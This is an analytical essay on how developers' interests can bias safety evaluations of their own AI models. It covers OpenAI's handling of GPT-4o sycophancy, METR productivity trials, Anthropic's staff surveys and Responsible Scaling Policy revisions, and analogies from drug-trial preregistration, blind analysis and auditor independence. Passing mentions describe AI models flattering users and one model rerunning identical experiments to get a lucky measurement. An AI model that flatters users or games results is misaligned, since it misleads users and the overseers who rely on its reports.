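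In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less sycophantic. Many users objected, and the company quickly made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. It retired the model in February 2026. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* cites people briefed on the decision, who said it was partly because OpenAI had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

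OpenAI therefore followed its users both when they liked a new version and when they disliked one. This fits either explanation, because user approval is both evidence that a product is good and a source of revenue. OpenAI acknowledges that it trusted user approval over its testers' doubts, but the public record does not establish that it would have judged the evidence differently with less to gain.

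### Whether the promised changes held

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals or imperfect measurements, even when trials with users looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

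OpenAI had tests for sycophancy within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.052 and 0.040 for the two main GPT-5 models (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were less common from the faster GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

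OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If it used the same method to grade the final tests, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well under that method. Some independent evidence supports a real change. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although that is a different skill from avoiding flattery. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health to its published results.

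OpenAI has announced at least some small updates, as promised. In June 2026, it made GPT-5.5 Instant "more fun to talk to". *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a public post and release notes explaining the change.

The promise to block launches is much harder to check, because an update that OpenAI holds back may never become public. The company has made some behavioral tests binding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. But OpenAI introduced these tests because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously, so they provide little evidence about whether a concern over flattery would stop a launch.

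Commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Tests of a ChatGPT update in August 2026 again gave conflicting evidence before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the new default model for paying users, did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of responses that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, though it had been 14.8% for a version released in May. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use would be far lower. In trials with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it launched the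 model.

This decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The user trials tested for the harm itself, whereas the earlier ones had mainly measured whether people liked the model. OpenAI also published the unfavorable result and said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. But it gave no figures for the trials, and conversations about self-harm are rare enough that a small trial could miss a real increase. The same report has no separate section on sycophancy, so readers cannot tell from it whether the improvement measured in GPT-5 has lasted.

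## Staff opinion as evidence about a developer's own models

In April 2025, OpenAI trusted its measurements over its testers' impressions, and the impressions turned out to be right. But in a trial published three months later, experienced programmers misjudged whether AI helped or hindered their own work.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They reported how long each task took, typically about two hours, and usually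 recorded their screens.

Most participants used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Participants forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by about 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. But they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition. A reviewer with a bonus likewise never sees what she would have concluded without it.

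Wanting to believe in the tools probably doesn't explain the whole error. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them more for better predictions. These two groups predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, which were even further off than the programmers' predictions. Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, but the evidence for this is inconclusive.

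The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It is more certain that the programmers misjudged the effect, because even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% of time they thought they had saved.

The 44% of programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed by about as much as the rest, so inexperience with the tool does not seem to explain the slowdown. A better objection is that the setting was unusual, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well and the projects were large and full of unwritten conventions that the AI could not draw on. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could have saved time in smaller or less familiar projects.

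### Why the slowdown is out of date

The 2025 result no longer describes current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new participants (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

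METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty without it. The tasks on which AI saved the most time were therefore the least likely to enter the experiment.

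Programmers may still know something about where AI helps. A blogger reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

People's estimates of their own gains have become much larger. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate among 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may barely need one.

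METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for the bias it revealed, or overcorrected. METR also examined seven people whose answers to at least two questions put the gain in value at tenfold or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Asking staff whether a model could replace a researcher

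AI companies have used staff judgment about their own models in safety decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists capabilities that require stronger safeguards. One threshold, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

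Anthropic used to rule out that a model could replace a junior researcher by using automated tests, reasoning that a model that fails such a researcher's tasks cannot do the job. By November 2025 the tests were nearly too easy for this purpose. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, just above 0.6, the score below which Anthropic could confidently rule out that ability. Passing short, well-defined tasks does not prove that a model can do a job, so the company also relied on a survey of its employees. The decision for Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on such a survey, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic ran another survey for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

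| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, in more varied roles | 18 |
| Answers suggesting that the model could replace an entry-level researcher | 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 2 said it already could, 3 said it likely could within three months | 1 said it already could, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |
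| Follow-up with these people | None reported | All five | None |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Nobody thought it had crossed the threshold | Nobody thought it had crossed the threshold | The answers were consistent with it not being a replacement |

Employees are worth asking because few other people have used the model on real research before release, and employees see weaknesses that short tests miss. Each employee who tried Opus 4.5 spent more than two hours testing it on their own work. Employees reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble revising its plans when it learned something new and keeping track of large programs. A realistic test of several weeks of research would be expensive to build, and a more capable model might soon reach the top score on it too.

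Choosing whom to survey is difficult because heavy users know the model best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic therefore included people in other roles in the second survey, which meant including some with less experience of what the model could do.

The rule for interpreting the answers also involved judgment. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic would rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median productivity estimate was below 3x. The first condition would still have been met if eight of the 18 participants had said it could. For Opus 4.6, the company set no passing mark in advance, although it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers.

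### Following up only the dissenters

In its Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely. Anthropic contacted the other five, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement. It said the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

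Several of those who said yes had given answers that seemed inconsistent, which was a reason to contact them. For example, some answers said that the model could replace a researcher but probably could not handle a week-long task even with help. But the other 11 may have misunderstood the question too. Suppose three people say yes by mistake and three others say no by mistake. Talking only to those who said yes corrects the first three errors and leaves the other three. This kind of follow-up can lower the number of yeses but cannot raise it, however fair each conversation is.

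A safer method is to apply the same check to everyone. In its May survey, METR checked every respondent's answers, assigned points for contradictory or implausible ones, and excluded the ten respondents with more than five points.

The wording of Anthropic's survey may also have encouraged low estimates. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic told employees at the start of the survey that their answers would help decide whether the stricter safety level applied. The main question appeared under a heading about capabilities that Anthropic did not expect in the next three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Even 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" therefore could not show that the chance was small.

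Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was therefore that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The test results gave the dissenters' view some support. On a task to make a program run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental tools, compared with 190-fold with the standard ones. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. It acknowledged that the tools, rather than the model, might be limiting performance.

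METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied largely on its own tests and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating research in a major field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the survey was weak evidence for it.

### What Anthropic used instead

By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had redefined the threshold, and it gave the survey less weight. It suspected that clarifying conversations would reduce the number of people who called the model a replacement, as they had with Opus 4.6, but it held none. Anthropic thus used the earlier follow-up, which could only have reduced the number of dissenters, as a reason to discount new ones.

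Anthropic now based the decision mainly on experience of using the model in daily work, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer. It supported this judgment with examples of failures. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. Such examples make the judgment easier to understand, but Anthropic chose them to illustrate its conclusion, and it admits that outsiders will find the basis for that conclusion hard to assess.

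Anthropic also began tracking an index that combines scores from many tests. By this measure, its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. If AI had caused this acceleration, Mythos Preview might have been close to the new threshold, which includes doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and its most direct evidence was interviews with the people involved. Its conclusion therefore still depended partly on staff opinion, and researchers have an obvious reason to credit themselves rather than their tools for a breakthrough.

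Employees also overrated the model. In the first weeks of use, some said that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it investigated only claims of success, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had credited to the model.

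Employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. By the same calculation, doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the estimate and the calculation. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, models the speed of research on better algorithms as

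(speed of labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45,

with both quantities measured relative to their current levels. If employees work four times as fast with the same computing power, this research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling it would take employees working 5.3 times as fast, far less than the roughly fortyfold gain that Anthropic's estimate implies. The exponents are rough guesses, but the disagreement shows how much depends on a conversion that the survey cannot settle.

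Redwood also doubts that the gain was fourfold, and guesses it was closer to 1.55 times. It criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the question or saying how seriously employees considered their answers. Still, it regards careful surveys of employees, managers and executives as one of the best ways to learn how much AI is speeding up a company's research, especially when outsiders cannot use the model.

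Later decisions have relied more visibly on other evidence. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the models were well below human researchers and that the pace of progress was on trend, and it cited METR's tests as consistent with this.

Researchers can also estimate productivity without asking employees. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the changes that OpenAI's engineers made to the public code of Codex, the company's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced programmer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, an engineer produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This method doesn't depend on the engineers' impressions, but it does depend on the AI models' estimates, and it doesn't measure whether the changes were worth making.

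### Misjudgment and motive

The METR trial is good evidence of misjudgment but not of motive, because the programmers had no clear stake in the result and outsiders made a larger error in the same direction. Anthropic's employees may have made a similar misjudgment when they first credited Mythos Preview with major discoveries.

Employees of an AI company have interests that could bias their judgment of a model's capabilities in either direction. Finding that a model falls below a threshold can spare the company extra safeguards, and researchers may dislike the idea that a program could do their job. But calling a model powerful makes its builders look good and can help the company attract customers and investors. Employees who worry about the risks may also want to warn others.

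Employees' interests may affect their answers differently depending on the question. In the Mythos Preview surveys, employees reported a large gain in productivity, but most did not think the model could replace a researcher. Both answers suit a company that wants to sell a powerful model without adding safeguards. Both may also be true, since a tool can greatly speed up a researcher's work without being able to do it alone.

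The company also had less to gain from a favorable answer about Opus 4.6 than it might seem, because it had already promised a sabotage risk report for any frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 within days of the launch.

The follow-up conversations are the clearest sign of bias in Anthropic's surveys, because they could change the result only in the company's favor. But this bias does not establish a motive. A busy team could introduce the same bias by checking the answers that surprised them and not thinking to check the rest.

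A randomized survey could help separate the two. Anthropic could give half the participants a neutral title and introduction and tell the other half what their answers would decide. If the second group rated the model as less capable, knowing the consequences would have affected their answers. With 16 or 18 people, however, the test would detect only a very large difference.

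## Fixing the test before the result is known

Anthropic set no passing mark for its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, so it had to decide what the answers meant after reading them. Medical researchers used to have similar freedom in drug trials. A trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can pick one where the drug did well, and if they want the drug to succeed, that choice will probably seem reasonable to them. Precommitment prevents this because researchers must state the main outcome and the passing mark in advance.

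### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). From 2000 onwards, researchers registered every trial's main outcome on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publishing the results, which nobody had done for the earlier trials. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

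If researchers can choose which outcome to report after seeing the results, a useless drug can look effective. Suppose they measure 10 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In a standard two-sided test, half of the false positives point to harm, so the chance of at least one false benefit is about 22%. These chances are lower when outcomes are related, as they usually are, but higher when researchers can also combine outcomes or change when they measure them.

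This alone would not explain the earlier success rate. If all 30 treatments had been useless and every team had chosen among 10 such outcomes, only about 7 would have reported a benefit. Either the researchers had many more options or some of the treatments worked.

The later trials provide better evidence that the choice of outcome mattered. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to call that measure the main outcome, the success rate might have been close to what it was before 2000.

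Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Comparisons were no tougher in the later trials, 64% of which used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Kaplan and Irvin also doubt that researchers had run out of good drugs, because regulators had already approved the treatments. But some of the later trials tested familiar treatments for new purposes, such as an antibiotic and vitamin E against heart disease, and these may have been unlikely to work.

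Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The later trials also more often counted deaths, heart attacks and other serious events, which are harder to change than blood pressure or the width of an artery. This difference in outcomes explains only part of the drop, because among trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables that used such events as the main outcome, roughly 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

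The timing of registration is another complication. Twelve of the later trials were first funded before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry. Their researchers must have registered them after starting work, though possibly before anyone knew the results.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Their 8% is also unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 analysis of very large trials in many areas of medicine, found that 33 of 120 (27.5%) significantly favored the treatment on the main outcome.

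### Accepting a study before it has results

Psychology offers a comparison that does not depend on what else changed around 2000. In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the research question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The researchers therefore don't need a positive result to get published.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

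The gap is large, but researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, such as surprising findings they want to replicate. The format also both restricts what researchers can do with their data and stops journals from rejecting negative results, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

### Hiding the answer during the analysis

Researchers cannot plan every analysis in full. Physicists discover faults in their equipment as they work and have to decide which ones to correct. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a physicist whose result disagrees with the accepted value. The physicist looks for mistakes and corrects them until the result agrees. Every correction may be right, but any remaining mistakes that push the result towards the accepted value go unnoticed.

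Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the answer until the analysis is finished. In one version, a computer adds a secret number to the result. If the result is 5.0 and the secret number is 2.7, the physicists see 7.7. They can tell that a correction has lowered the result by 0.2, but not whether it has brought the result closer to the value they expect. A language model uses the same principle when it consults a blinded copy of itself.

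According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), particle physicists first used blind analysis after Luis Alvarez examined a group's claim to have discovered free quarks. Alvarez noticed that the group had corrected its data in several ways and chosen which experimental runs to include, and he suggested that it do a blind analysis. The group published no further results on free quarks.

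The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis in a 2015 essay in *Nature*, according to Stanford News (2015). Inside Higher Ed reports that they saw particular potential for the method in biology, psychology and the social sciences. They thought motives such as wanting to support one's own theory or to avoid publishing an odd result could distort an analysis.

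Not all physicists support blinding. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that there is little evidence of bias in physics and that blinding makes it harder to find errors and follow up surprises. Golub describes how one team searching for a rare particle decay concentrated on reducing background noise, because an earlier experiment had suggested a very low upper limit on any signal. The signal turned out to be about a hundred times larger than that limit and could have been seen on the first day. Blinding can delay discoveries, although in this case the team's expectations also kept it from looking for a larger signal.

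Physicists also disagree about what to do if they find a mistake after seeing the answer. By an unwritten rule, they change nothing unless it would be stupid not to. Golub describes a group in Irvine that measured gravity while someone outside the group kept the exact value of one mass secret. The group later improved its analysis and published both the blind result and the improved one. Golub counts this against blinding, because the group published a result it knew to be flawed. But publishing both let readers see how the later changes affected the result.

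### Registration without enforcement

Registering an outcome in advance does little good if nobody checks whether the published paper reports it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial begins if they disclose and explain the change.

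In 58 of the 67 trials, the paper did not follow this rule. On average, papers added 5.4 outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The researchers sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Both said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, yet their papers reported unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also said that interested readers could compare a paper with its plan themselves. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial.

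The figure of 58 trials probably overstates the problem, because a trial counted if even one secondary outcome was missing. Thirteen trials left out a main outcome altogether. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones. That is true, but CONSORT already allows for it. Goldacre and colleagues added two unplanned outcomes to their own study and disclosed them.

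These results show that precommitment needs someone to enforce it. The later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's study had a funder that promoted transparency and was often directly involved, which may help explain why so few reported a benefit.

### How Anthropic changed its thresholds

AI companies have made similar commitments about their own products, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. However, Anthropic chooses the policy's thresholds, tests its own models against them and can rewrite the policy.

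Anthropic lists its revisions in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). These are some of the most important:

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models every three months | Test every six months | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough tests |
| October 2024 | Use tests specified in advance | Make a case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and soon go out of date |
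| May 2025 | Protect models from theft by insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Also exclude other sophisticated insiders and everyone a state has compromised | Few employees could steal a model, and the main risks do not depend on theft |
| February 2026 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Carry out the company's own safety plans, and delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | If one company pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace |
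| April 2026 | Ambiguous wording about AI doubling the rate of progress | AI capabilities must improve twice as fast; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough | Readers had pointed out the ambiguity |
| July 2026 | Unclear whether AI's contribution counts if overall progress is not speeding up | Overall progress must double | The threshold is meant to catch AI that rapidly accelerates its own development |

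Anthropic changed its policy in October 2024 after failing to follow the old version exactly. It disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late and that one set was not designed to establish the required safety margin. It then extended the interval between tests and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. The three-day delay was trivial, but replacing the fixed margin was a bigger change because Anthropic could now decide what counted as a pass after seeing how a model performed, as it later did with Opus 4.6.

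The May 2025 revision relaxed a security requirement in the month Anthropic first activated the safeguards that included it. Anthropic's reasons may be sound, but they would have been just as sound a year earlier. The company may have examined the requirement more carefully once it had to meet it, or may have found it inconvenient.

The February 2026 rewrite changed the most. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version requires a delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also requires a delay if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither rule applies in a close race with a careless rival, when Anthropic would lose the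 most by delaying. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic said that governments had acted more slowly than it hoped and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It could have made the future safeguards easy to comply with, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

GovAI, a research organization, welcomed the new public reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but noted that they still relied largely on the company's own account. It worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep.

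### Redefining a threshold that is close

Anthropic began the 2026 revisions when its models were already close to a threshold. On February 10, it said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, it published the rewritten policy. In the version in force since July, the test is instead whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

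The old threshold would have triggered a written report on the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. The new policy requires such reports regularly, so the change, though it looks convenient, mattered less than it might seem.

The April clarification also came at a useful time for Anthropic. If the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, the fourfold gain that employees reported that month with Claude Mythos Preview would have put the company well past it. Anthropic's interpretation is still the more natural one, because the earlier wording referred to two years of AI progress in one year.

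The July revision took effect a week before the date Anthropic used for its next risk assessment. In that assessment, published in August, Anthropic concluded that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, disagreed with how the public version presented the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low.

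*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public findings that it had. Even after several revisions, informed people could disagree about what the rule implied.

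The July revision may not have affected the result, because it ruled out cases in which AI's contribution only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, and Anthropic's overall progress was speeding up.

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement, which Zinner found in an amended prospectus, was based on what Anthropic expected from future models. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. The announcement is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep redefining the threshold to avoid reaching it. But a company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks, so the announcement may be weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done without that pressure.

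### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI presented the change as a way to respond to shifts at the frontier of AI development.

To use the exception, OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

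Fortune reported that critics singled out this clause. It could let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If a rival releases a system with almost no safeguards, OpenAI would need very few to be stricter than that rival. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent a large reduction in safeguards, but the risk is difficult to estimate, and OpenAI makes the estimate and would benefit from a low one. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept its safety staff's recommendations, with oversight from a committee of the board.

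Still, OpenAI wrote the exception down before using it. A company that promises never to adjust its requirements may adjust them anyway under pressure, with no conditions set in advance. The public can at least check whether OpenAI acknowledges an adjustment, even if it cannot check the risk estimate behind it.

### Telling learning from convenience

Early thresholds were often badly drawn, and a company that refused to correct them would be less safe. For example, Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge used to assess weapons risk, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though they didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

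This is a strong argument for replacing the tests. It is a weaker argument for dropping the promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards, because a company can keep that promise while improving how it measures danger. Anthropic's main reason for dropping it was competition, which already existed in 2023. The company had since learned that governments would not act as soon as it had hoped. But it had also learned that keeping the promise might be very expensive, and a motivated reasoner would find that lesson especially persuasive.

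It would help to know whether a company changes a rule before or after it learns how its next model performs. Publication dates don't reliably show this, since staff may have seen early results months earlier. A company could avoid this problem by applying any looser rule only to models it has not yet started training.

It also matters who approves the change. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The same two officials make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so the people proposing a new rule usually know which models it would affect. The trust cannot veto changes, although in April 2026 Anthropic gave it the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

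The direction of the changes is weaker evidence. If new information were equally likely to justify tightening or loosening a rule, the chance of six loosening changes in a row would be 1 in 64. But a company that deliberately started with cautious rules would expect to loosen them as it learned more. Anthropic's record is also mixed. In 2024 and 2025 it added thresholds while relaxing other requirements, and in 2026 it added duties to report while weakening its duty to delay.

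The Irvine physicists' solution would suit AI companies well. A company that changes a threshold could assess its next model under both the old rule and the new one, and publish both results. The timing of the change hardly matters if the verdicts agree, and if they differ, readers can judge whether the company's reasons justify the difference. This would not work when the old test has become useless, but it would have been easy for most of the changes to Anthropic's policy.

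On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was costly because Anthropic earns money from releasing models, which suggests that commercial interest does not settle every decision. But Anthropic described the pause as its own choice, so it can presumably also choose to end it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. Anthropic could not revise those limits on its own.

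## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even when a company cannot rewrite a rule, someone still has to check whether the company follows it. In finance, food safety and many other fields, companies hire and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

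In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have outside auditors measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, then sent a report to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator.

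The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certification. The regulator could close a polluting factory or have its electricity cut off.

Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. One reason may be that an auditor who did the work properly at the usual price would have lost money. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analyzing all the required samples cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

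### What the reform changed

For 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator put a randomly chosen half of 473 factories under new rules:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The factory paid whatever it had agreed with the auditor | A common pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | The regulator's review was mostly a formality | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning |
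| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

Random assignment prevented factories from choosing lenient auditors and auditors from attracting clients with a reputation for leniency. Auditors were paid from a common pool, so their fee no longer depended on their findings, and the fee was high enough to cover the work. The colleges usually repeated a reading about ten days after the auditor's visit, measuring the same pollutant at the same place. They did not audit factories of this kind, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

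To measure accuracy in the second year, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

(auditor's reading − college's reading) / (standard deviation of the colleges' readings),

then averaged the results, giving air and water equal weight. A score of 0 meant that the auditor's readings matched the colleges' on average. A figure that was too high for one pollutant could offset one that was too low for another, so the score penalized a consistent lean more than random error. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned a third less.

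### Effects on reports and pollution

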